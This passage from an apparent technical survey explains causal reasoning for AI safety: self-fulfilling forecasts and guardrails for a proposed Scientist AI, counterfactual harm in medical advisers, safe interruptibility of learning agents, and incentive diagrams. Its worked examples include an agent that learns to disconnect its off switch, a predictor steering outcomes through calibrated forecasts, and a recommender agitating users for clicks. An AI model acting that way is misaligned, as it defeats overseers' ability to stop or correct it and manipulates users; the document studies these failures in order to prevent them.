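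The answer is simpler if it must be an interval, a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and people react to a range as they would to some number within it. It then runs from the outcome when no answer is given to the self-consistent forecast that repeated revision would reach. For the company that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, the interval runs from 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast.

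Every f(C) concerns a single altered world, so the proposal needs no coupling. But f is difficult to estimate, because in each case people react only to the set the oracle actually announces. Heitzig lists this estimation problem among the open questions, along with the choice between the smallest set and the even-handed one. That choice matters to the founder, who learns little from a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Consistency can fail if V=blank covers both a forecast erased at random and an oracle's refusal to answer. People may stay calm when they know a machine erased the forecast at random, but suspect bad news when they see an oracle refuse.

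### What the Scientist AI has to predict

Heitzig offers the set as an addition to the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would understand the world without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would answer questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories that might explain its data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. This averaging makes it less likely to be overconfident, but doesn't settle what it should say when its answer affects the outcome.

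Heitzig says the programme has suggested counterfactual questions, the simplest of which would suppose that someone deletes the answer. The programme's own overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes training with questions about how probable an event would be "if you were to output q", for different values of q. People do read an answer in these hypothetical cases, and the question is what they would do after each possible one. Fornasiere and colleagues regard getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem.

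*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal specification built on SCMs. A *predictor* estimates probabilities, and a *scaffold*, the program code around it, determines what to release. The released answer, V, is a variable in the causal model, separate from the predictor's own estimate. The predictor must treat a release as an intervention, so conditions such as "the system has announced q" may change the probabilities it gives to future events but not to past ones. It must therefore estimate P(B_{V=q} = 1) for any q. One permitted value of V is "no prediction", so the counterfactual oracle's question is a special case.

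Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor about such interventions by creating small, artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to its data. Like Holtman's oracle, the predictor would have to generalise from these to forecasts that matter. Instead of using erasure, they restrict training. The data stay fixed during a training run, and the consequences of released answers may not influence the objective, the updates or the choice among saved versions of the network. New observations can be added only to the dataset for a later run. Restricting the choice among versions addresses part of the selection problem that erasure leaves open, but it doesn't stop customers from preferring oracles whose forecasts came true.

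Several values of q may be self-consistent. The specification has the scaffold choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to pick the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the founder's failure counted as the harm, it would pick q = 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the answer that commits to the least about the future, which is closer to Heitzig's rule. Both approaches keep the choice out of the trained network, but under the harm criterion the whole system still steers the outcome towards a goal its designers have written down.

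If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release one that comes close. For the plant, the closest is a forecast just above 5%, which is wrong by about four percentage points. This forecast happens to be high enough to prompt the repairs, but only because of where the operators' threshold lies.

Self-consistency alone is a weak safeguard against steering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the probability the system announces, as long as this is between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could therefore drive the number towards 3 by announcing ¾ whenever it was below 3 and ¼ whenever it was above, and each forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

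To exclude such behaviour, Bengio and colleagues want training to respect the symmetries of the predictor's initial beliefs, a condition they call *consequence invariance*. Up and down are mirror images in the example, so a predictor that respects the symmetry cannot favour 3 over −3. It could still pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and they acknowledge that the condition does not prevent this.

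A separate check, the *guardrail*, compares the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a chosen threshold. For the companies with nervous lenders, the self-consistent forecast is a 30% chance of failure, compared with 10% if the system abstains. Releasing the forecast raises the log-odds by about 1.35, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it. Like attainable utility preservation, the guardrail only subtracts one single-world quantity from another, so it doesn't require identifying which companies would have failed anyway.

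## An adviser judged by the harm it causes

A guardrail that compares the probability of harm with and without an answer works with averages, so it could approve a medical adviser that saves many patients but makes a few worse off. A patient who got worse after following the advice may ask whether they would have recovered if they had ignored it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this question into a measure of harm and an objective for training agents.

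They start from a common philosophical account, in which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. "Without it" needs a definite alternative, so they compare the action with a default action d. For a drug, the default might be a placebo. For a negligent medical decision, it might be the standard clinical policy. If A is the action and U is the person's utility, the *counterfactual harm* in a case is

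E[max(0, U_{A=d} − U) | the action, context and outcome of this case].

The maximum means that a case counts only if the default would have been better. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over cases gives

E[U_{A=a}] − E[U_{A=d}] = expected benefit − expected harm.

The left side is a difference between single-world averages, but both terms on the right are cross-world. An experiment can therefore measure how much benefit exceeds harm, but usually not how large either one is.

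### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues introduce the idea with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but their mixes of patients differ:

| Patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
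| Recovers with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Recovers only with treatment (helped) | 30% | 40% |
| Recovers only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 10% |
| Dies with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived. The 10% harm from treatment 2 assumes that it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. Treatment 2 kills another 10% who would have died anyway, but those deaths do not count as harm under the definition.

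An agent that maximises the recovery rate has no preference between the treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore have the agent maximise the expected value of U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. If λ is above 3, treatment 2 scores below 0.5, the score for no treatment.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return, and with enough harm aversion it makes the trade,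 which cannot leave her worse off. Comparing worlds is unusually easy here because, as long as Alice's trades are too small to move the market, prices show what her original investment would have earned.

Medicine rarely offers such a record. Richens and colleagues apply their objective to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and find that a slightly lower dose would reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect. But the model adds the same noise term to a patient's outcome at every dose, so the noise cancels when we compare a dose with no dose. De Lara warned that modellers might choose this coupling without noticing. Drawing the noise afresh for each dose would leave the distribution of outcomes at each dose unchanged but raise the estimate of harm.

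### Objectives that use only actual outcomes

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome that actually occurs. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. Their main theorem concerns a default action and two others, none of which is so good or bad that the user would rank it the same way whatever the outcome. They prove that, for any factual objective, the environment can change so that a policy that maximises the objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent is retrained in the new environment.

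We can see why by exchanging the two treatments. Suppose a designer penalises deaths under treatment 2 more heavily, so that the agent chooses treatment 1. If the treatments' effects are then swapped, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so the objective still favours treatment 1, which now harms 10% of patients. The theorem has one trivial exception, an adviser that always recommends the default, since the default does no harm by definition.

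The harm-penalised objective is never strictly harmful when λ is positive, provided that the agent calculates harm from a correct SCM of the new environment. The swap changes no recovery rate, so an agent that retrains on outcomes alone cannot detect it, however good it is at counterfactual reasoning. Richens and colleagues say they assume knowledge of the SCM, and they discuss upper bounds on harm for agents that lack it.

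### How many patients the advice makes worse off

Suppose a trial of an AI adviser finds that 80% of patients recover if they follow its advice and 50% recover if they don't. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the advice makes between 0% and 20% of patients worse off, and the share it helps is always 30 percentage points larger. Different assumptions select different values:

| Assumption | What it asserts | Worse off | Helped |
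|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The advice never hurts anyone | 0% | 30% |
| Independence | Knowing how a patient would do without the advice is no help in predicting how they would do with it | 10% | 40% |
| Complete rescue | Everyone who would fail to recover alone recovers with the advice | 20% | 50% |

The trial is compatible with all three. Independence seems unlikely in medicine, because healthier patients tend to do better whatever they are told. If this tendency is the only link between the two outcomes, fewer than 10% are worse off.

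If λ is below 1.5, a harm-averse adviser can give the advice under any of the three assumptions, because it scores above 0.5 even when it harms 20% of patients. At λ = 2, the score can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and the adviser should give the advice only if it harms fewer than 15% of patients.

More detailed measurements can replace an assumption. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn show in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that experiments determine the share of patients harmed exactly only if, in every group of patients we can distinguish, the outcome is certain under at least one option. Suppose a blood test separates the 80% of patients who always recover with the advice from the 20% who never do. If half of the smaller group recover without the advice, the advice makes exactly 10% of all patients worse off.

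### Should response types guide decisions?

A patient's *response type* is the pair of outcomes they would have with and without treatment. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) question whether doctors and regulators should base decisions on response types, which they can almost never observe. They contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a patient's expected utility, given the relevant features known beforehand, is lower with treatment than without it. Interventionist harm, like Carey and Everitt's caution about shutdown, concerns averages. The adviser above causes no interventionist harm, because following its advice raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 80%.

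Sarvet and Stensrud argue that judging treatments by their average outcomes is closer to medical practice. Doctors meet the standard of care if they choose a treatment that trials have found to be no worse on average than the alternative, even though it may be worse for some patients. A policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will, in general, let more people die than one that minimises deaths. Nobody can check afterwards whether the policy achieved the utility it was designed for, since that utility depends on response types. When trials give only a range for harm, somebody must also choose a rule for deciding under that uncertainty, such as minimising the worst-case regret, and different rules lead to different treatments. Sarvet and Stensrud nevertheless say they promote neither approach.

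Dawid and Senn take a firmer position on a group of patients in which 49% recover with a drug and 21% without it. They would treat everyone in the group, because any other rule based on the same information leads to fewer recoveries, and they find it hard to see how such a rule could be ethical. This is a strong objection to withholding an effective drug, but not to preferring treatment 1 over treatment 2 in the example by Richens and colleagues, since that preference leads to no fewer recoveries.

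The recovery rates of 49% and 21% come from the work of Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who think data can reveal more about response types than a trial alone suggests. Their *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) combines trials with records of patients' own choices, much as the shutdown example combined an experiment with records of normal use.

In Mueller and Pearl's main example, the trial alone implies that the drug harms between 0% and 21% of men. In the records, 70% of men choose the drug and 70% of those recover, which is 49% of all men. The trial found that 49% would also recover if every man took the drug, so the 30% who avoid it would never recover on it. But 70% of the men who avoid the drug recover without it, so the drug would harm 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The drug's average effect is positive, and Mueller and Pearl conclude that only a counterfactual analysis detects the harm.

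In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that the comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the records. The records also show which treatment each man would choose for himself, called the natural value of the treatment. Giving the drug to men who would avoid it reduces their recovery rate from 70% to zero. This is interventionist harm, and doctors can identify the men affected by asking patients what they want. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that, with properly combined data, the lower bound on counterfactual harm is above zero exactly when the drug causes interventionist harm among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

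The rejoinder succeeds on detecting harm, and it replaces a cross-world claim with a single-world claim about a natural value. An AI adviser could collect the same information by asking users what they plan to do before showing them its advice. But the theorem covers only whether the data prove that some harm exists. In the trial with recovery rates of 80% and 50%, the lower bound on the share of patients harmed is zero, and neither analysis detects any harm. A strongly harm-averse adviser still needs to know whether the true share is closer to 0% or 20%.

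### Russian roulette and a circle of treatments

Critics have also asked whether it is rational to give harm extra weight even when we know everyone's response type. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must play with a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching from the six-chamber gun to the seven-chamber gun has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have survived. If we count a death caused by switching twice as heavily as a life saved, 10/42 outweighs 6/42, and the rule favors the more dangerous gun.

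This result depends on the coupling. If everyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the seven-chamber gun, switching harms nobody and the same rule recommends it. Gelman and Mikhaeil instead propose treating the spin as chance rather than as a fixed fact about the player. Each player then has a survival probability of 5/6 with one gun and 6/7 with the other, so switching makes nobody worse off. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in people with a different genetic condition. One condition is found in a sixth of the population and the other in a seventh. The probabilities are the same, but switching antidotes sacrifices particular people, so giving harm extra weight is easier to defend.

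Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that whether the recommendation is absurd depends on the setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of arrestees and cause the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who worries about coercion by the state might reasonably choose release. They also object that averaging over chance first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest, generally removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve.

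A further problem appears with more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the others | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
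| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for a sixth | 3.5 |

Under any coupling, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on none than on weak ones. An adviser that recommends a change whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move a patient from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to none. Interventionist harm cannot produce this cycle, because it gives each treatment a single expected utility.

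The circle arises because the default changes after each step. With a fixed default, as in Richens and colleagues' definition, every treatment gets one harm-penalised score, so ranking treatments by score cannot produce a circle. Koch and colleagues conclude more generally that preferences over complete sets of potential outcomes satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that violations appear only when we translate them in certain ways into preferences over actual outcomes. Designers of a harm-averse adviser should therefore be careful about updating the default each time a user accepts its advice.

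In May 2026, Mikhaeil returned to the debate with *The Application Matters*, a post on Gelman's blog. He accepts that intuitions about roulette may not carry over to medicine, and asks whether "first, do no harm" means that harm should have extra weight. The phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and the physician Louis Lasagna observed that anyone who followed it literally would deny patients important therapy. Mikhaeil reads the older Hippocratic advice, "to help, or at least to do no harm", as a commitment to each patient rather than a rule for optimising treatment. One commenter compared the extra weight to omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act, and argued that people would reject it if they didn't know which group they would be in.

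### Losses that an experiment can settle

Some objectives that mention several potential outcomes are nevertheless measurable. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove exactly which ones. A loss is *additive* if it has the form

loss(a) = Σ_k w_k(a, Y_{A=k}) + c(all potential outcomes).

Each term in the sum except the last depends on the chosen action a and on one potential outcome. The last term can combine potential outcomes in any way but must not depend on the action, so it cancels when we compare policies, even if it is unknown. Koch and Imai prove that randomised data identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive.

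To see why, return to the adviser with recovery rates of 80% and 50%. Let the loss be 1 whenever a patient fails to recover. We can add a charge of 0.4 for giving advice to someone who would have recovered without it:

loss(advise) = (1 − Y_{A=1}) + 0.4 Y_{A=0}.

This involves both potential outcomes of the same patient, but in separate terms. Its expected value is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 with advice and 0.5 without, so the adviser should give advice.

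Now replace the charge with a harm penalty of 2:

loss(advise) = (1 − Y_{A=1}) + 2 Y_{A=0}(1 − Y_{A=1}).

The last term multiplies the two outcomes, so its average depends on how many patients are worse off. The expected loss can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and the trial does not determine whether advising is better. The table shows how much advising adds to the loss for each response type.

| Response type | Additive loss | Loss with harm penalty |
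|---|---|---|
| Helped | −1 | −1 |
| Harmed | 1.4 | 3 |
| Recovers either way | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fails to recover either way | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we take 1% of patients out of each of the bottom two rows and add 1% to each of the top two. Neither recovery rate changes, so no trial can detect the difference. Under the additive loss, the top two entries and the bottom two both sum to 0.4, so the expected loss doesn't change either. With the harm penalty, the sums are 2 and 0, so each such move makes advising look worse by 0.02. Sarvet and Stensrud mention the same test under the name "gain equality".

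Monotonicity avoids the problem by assuming that no patient is harmed, which leaves the harmed row empty, so we cannot move patients in this way. Koch and Imai prove that under this assumption every loss is additive if outcomes are binary. The harm penalty is then measurable, but this is little help for a harm-averse adviser because the penalty is always zero when no patient is harmed.

With only two actions, an additive loss always ranks policies in the same way as some loss based on actual outcomes. In the example, we could replace the penalty for unnecessary advice by subtracting 0.4 from the loss for each recovery without advice. This equivalence can fail with three actions. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and the loss includes a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. Comparing detention with release then involves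 the outcome under supervision, which neither decision produces. No loss based on actual outcomes can reproduce this comparison, but a randomised experiment can still measure the penalty because it depends on only one potential outcome. If we instead penalise the judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but would not have done so under supervision, the penalty depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision, and the experiment no longer determines which policy is best.

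## A learner interrupted during training

Asking a learning agent to shut down while it is still training may change what it learns. The question "what would the agent have done if people had asked?" can therefore refer either to the agent as it was actually trained or to the agent it would have become if the requests had been part of its training. The two answers can be opposite.

Suppose an agent starts each episode by deciding whether to leave its off switch connected. Finishing the day's work earns a reward of 1, and disconnecting the switch reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. If somebody requests a shutdown while the switch is connected, the agent stops and earns nothing. If the switch is disconnected, requests have no effect. During training, people request a shutdown in 5% of episodes. Leaving the switch connected therefore earns 0.95 on average and disconnecting it earns 0.9, so the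 agent learns to leave it connected.

If people had asked the agent to shut down in half of all episodes instead of 5%, the result would depend on whether the change came before or after training. If it came after, the policy would stay the same and the agent would shut down in 50% of episodes. If it came before, leaving the switch connected would earn only 0.5, so the agent would learn to disconnect it and never shut down. The agent trained at 5% is obedient, because it would shut down in any episode where somebody set H to 0, but the same training process produces a disobedient agent when people ask in more than 10% of episodes.

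Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call the first kind of change a *post-policy* intervention and the second a *pre-policy* intervention. The difference lies in what the agent could take into account when it settled on a policy. In the example, the request rate affects shutdowns along two paths:

```
request rate → requests → shutdown
request rate → policy   → shutdown
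```

A change after training acts only along the upper path and leaves the policy at its natural value. The recommender's effect on clicks had a similar structure, with opinions in place of the policy. Here the two paths are easier to separate because a developer can choose different request rates for training and testing. Both readings are therefore single-world claims that an experiment can check. If the agent keeps training after release, a rise in requests first produces more shutdowns and then none.

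### Training that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for training methods that don't teach an agent to avoid being stopped. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside then earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

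Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. If people interrupt only the trips that are going badly, the remaining trips all look successful. Utility indifference has the same flaw when it averages over runs without a request.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When somebody presses the button at step t, the agent switches with probability θ_t to an imposed policy, such as stopping all movement or backing away from a cliff. This probability must rise towards 1 over time. It is part of the agent's design and doesn't depend on how often people press the button.

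A training method is *safely interruptible* if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every imposed policy, some such schedule of θ_t gives

V(best policy) − V(learned policy) → 0

with probability 1. Both values are expected future rewards from the point that the interrupted agent has reached, assuming no further interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time go to zero. Either way, the agent must learn to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

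Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning from rewards. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves the relevant entry towards a target that depends on the reward r and the next state s′:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all possible next actions a′
Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

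The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Q-learning's target uses the best next action even if an interruption forces a different one. Interruptions change which table entries the agent updates and how often, but if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges to the same limit regardless of the interruptions. The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and suitably decreasing step sizes.

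Sarsa's target includes the imposed actions, so the values it learns take future interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to prove that this can lead it to learn the wrong policy. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, it can earn 1 again, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns 0. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, moving to state 2 is worth 2 and always staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

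The repair is small. *Safe Sarsa* updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one, and it then converges to the same limit as Q-learning. In the example with the off switch, ignoring discounting, the three methods learn these values when people ask in half of all episodes:

| Method | Leave switch connected | Disconnect switch | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
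| Q-learning | 1 | 0.9 | Leave connected |
| Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.9 | Disconnect |
| Safe Sarsa | 1 | 0.9 | Leave connected |

The first row assumes that a request makes the agent take the action "stop". If the switch instead cuts the power while the agent records its action as "work", the lost reward lowers the agent's estimate of the value of working. Q-learning then also assigns the connected switch a value of 0.5 and learns to disconnect it. Whether an agent is safely interruptible therefore depends on both the learning method and how engineers build the interruption.

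The guarantee also relies on some interruptions failing during training, because if every interruption took effect from the start, the agent might never explore the states where people interrupt it. One schedule that allows enough exploration sets θ_t, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to 1 − c/log t, for a constant c of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c would make failures rarer but slow exploration. An agent in training under such a schedule isn't obedient, although it approaches obedience over time.

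### Why the limit needs no coupling

Safe interruptibility compares what an agent learns with interruptions to what it should learn without them. For a single training run, this looks like a cross-world comparison between the run with interruptions and the same run without them. Suppose that after 10,000 steps, 20% of interrupted agents and 20% of uninterrupted agents would disconnect the switch. The share of runs in which the interruptions changed the agent's choice could be anything from 0% to 40%.

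This ambiguity disappears for Q-learning in the limit. The Q-table converges to the same values with probability 1 in both worlds, so the two outcomes have only one possible joint distribution. The ambiguity would remain for a method that settled on different policies by chance, even if interruptions didn't change the probability of each policy.

The definition itself avoids the comparison in another way, by evaluating both policies from the same point in the interrupted run. Orseau and Armstrong chose this because an agent in a general environment can make mistakes it never recovers from. As a result, the definition doesn't count damage that the interruptions cause. If an interruption leaves the robot in a ditch, the definition compares the robot's policy with the best policy available from there.

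Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and are the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. Ignoring interruptions is also not always desirable. If a robot shuts down every night at two, its owners would like it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to do so.

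### A node for every rule

An ordinary causal graph of one episode does not represent training. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) form a *mechanised causal graph* by adding a second node for each variable, which represents the rule that determines it. The rule for a decision is the agent's policy, and the rule for any other variable is the function or set of probabilities that links it to its causes.

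Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses a direction D, but the floor is icy, so its position X matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and U is 1 if the mouse finds it:

```
policy for D  ←  rule for X, rule for U
     ↓               ↓           ↓
     D        →      X     →     U
```

The arrows into the policy mean that the mouse would learn to behave differently if the ice or the cheese followed different rules. A mouse that has learned to go right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter reverses the odds for a single episode, the mouse still goes right and finds it 30% of the time. If the odds change for good, the mouse learns to go left and again finds the cheese 70% of the time. Changes to the lower row of the graph represent interventions after training, and changes to the upper row represent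 interventions before it.

Kenton and colleagues use these arrows to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen.

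A mechanised model is still an SCM, so all four formalisms can describe training once a model includes the policy as a variable. With potential outcomes, the intervention can be on the request rate instead of a single request. In a twin network, the two worlds share a policy node if the change comes after training and have separate ones if it comes before. A SWIG can split the node for the request rule. However, an intervention in an SCM is assumed to replace one function and leave the others unchanged, which may not hold for a learner because replacing one rule before training may also change the policy.

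Cycles are a larger departure, because a model with cycles may have several solutions or none. They arise when several agents adapt to one another, so that each policy depends on the others. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and studying subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The game has several equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

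Suppose somebody sends every worker to university. If the firm's policy is already fixed, the worker's expected payoff can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, because in some equilibria nobody studies and the firm may reject the rare graduate. If the firm knows about the change in advance, a degree no longer distinguishes hard workers from lazy ones, so the firm does best by hiring everyone, and the worker's payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one value for each equilibrium.

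Counterfactuals about a particular run require two further choices. The first is which policies carry over into the altered world. By default, Hammond and colleagues recalculate all policies after a pre-policy change, but they also describe a method that keeps every policy the change cannot affect. The second is a coupling, which specifies how an agent's random choices in different situations and under different policies are related. Hammond and colleagues assume these choices are independent. For the agent that stops in 90% of runs when asked and 10% when not, this implies that in 10% of the runs where it was asked and did not stop, it would have stopped if it had not been asked. The corresponding figure is 100% in model A and 0% in model B. They acknowledge that other constructions are possible and that the choice can affect the answer.

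A change may be visible to only some parties. A company might announce a new off switch to its users while keeping the model frozen, or retrain the model without telling the users. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to such cases by letting each agent adapt only to the changes it can see. It shows how to build any intervention from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a rule, adding a variable and removing a variable.

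### Retraining as an experiment

Kenton and colleagues also describe how to test for each arrow by holding every other variable and rule fixed by intervention, training the system under two versions of the rule in question, and comparing the policies it learns. To test the arrow from the request rule to the policy, a developer could train many copies of the agent with requests in 5% of episodes and many with requests in 50%, and count how many in each group disconnect the switch. This compares two distributions, so it doesn't require knowing what a particular copy would have learned in the other group.

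In the same experiment, if interruptions replace the agent's actions and training runs long enough, the interruption rule affects Sarsa's policy but not Q-learning's. The lack of an arrow from the interruption rule to the policy is not enough for safe interruptibility, because an agent that learns nothing also lacks that arrow and may never find the best policy.

Further tests show whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means. In the mouse example, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and then changes how slippery the ice is. The mouse no longer adapts, so its position matters to it only as a way to reach the cheese. The mouse still adapts when the rule for U changes; U itself has no further effects to cut. As a check, the experimenter cuts all the effects of the mouse's decision. If the policy still changes, something other than the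 decision's consequences must explain the change.

One clear difference between the learned policies establishes an arrow, apart from sampling error, but ruling one out would require trying every version of the rule with every setting of everything else. In the switch example, comparing request rates of 2% and 8% would show no difference, because the agent changes its policy only above 10%. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents also assumes that the agents choose optimal policies and never switch between equally good ones without a reason. Large neural networks may not meet either condition.

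### One learner, two diagrams

Carey compares impact incentives with instrumental control incentives using a Q-learner, in an example that comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Whether the Q-learner has an instrumental control incentive depends on which part of it we draw as the agent. Suppose it shows a user either a calm video or a provocative one, and the provocative video makes the user agitated. Agitated users click on 8 of the next items and calm users on 5, and the reward R is the number of clicks. The Q-learner learns the estimates Q(provocative) = 8 and Q(calm) = 5, so it shows the provocative video.

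In the first description, the whole program is an agent that maximises reward. With X for the user's mood, the diagram is

```
D → X → R        (utility: R)
```

If we keep the provocative video but give the user the mood the calm video would have produced, the reward falls from 8 to 5. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

In the second description, the agent is only the part of the program that picks the video with the highest current estimate:

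```
D → X → R
D → Q(D)         (utility: Q(D))
```

Changing the mood in the same way now leaves the utility at 8, because the estimate depends only on the choice of video. The incentive is gone, but the program hasn't changed and still shows the provocative video. As Carey notes, any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective as before.

Retraining shows what the second diagram leaves out. Suppose agitated users start to click on only 3 items. A program that has stopped learning still shows the provocative video, because its estimate is still 8. If it trains again, the estimate falls to 3 and it switches to the calm video. The program's policy thus depends on how mood affects clicks, and the dependence runs through the estimates:

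```
rule for R → rule for Q → policy for D
```

Kenton and colleagues discuss a related design, the actor-critic, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting the reward. If we draw only the critic as an agent, neither the state nor the reward has an instrumental control incentive, although the system as a whole clearly acts to influence both. Their procedure finds two agents, but the definition of the incentive covers only a single agent, so it no longer applies. The incentive reappears in a coarser diagram that treats the system as one agent.

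Everitt, Fox and colleagues say in an Alignment Forum post that the single-decision test can be used only if no other rule adapts to the relevant change. The second description of the Q-learner violates this condition because the estimates adapt. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks may also violate it, since a click model trained on past users can learn the effect of posts on opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the original diagram of that recommender looks the same whether or not this happens, so the diagram alone can't establish that the design is safe.

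A claim that a system has no incentive to influence people should therefore specify which part of the system counts as the agent, and which other parts learn. The modeler still has to choose a diagram after adding nodes for the rules. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their procedure can find an agent in a model with rule nodes but not in essentially the same model without them. The results of a retraining experiment don't depend on which variables we label as decisions, although the experimenter still has to choose what to vary and what to measure.

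An agent's incentives can also depend on its stage of training. Carey considers a combination lock that opens only if an agent enters 9 twice. An agent that has learned to enter the first 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, but one that still enters 8 first does not, because the second digit then makes no difference. Testing a half-trained agent can therefore miss an incentive that appears only once the agent is more competent.

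## A language-model agent replayed with the same random numbers

Retraining many copies of an agent shows how they differ on average. To find out what one particular run would have done if asked to stop, a programmer can restore the agent's saved state, insert the request, and restart the random number generator from the same seed, the number that determines everything the generator will produce. The replay seems to show directly how that run would have responded.

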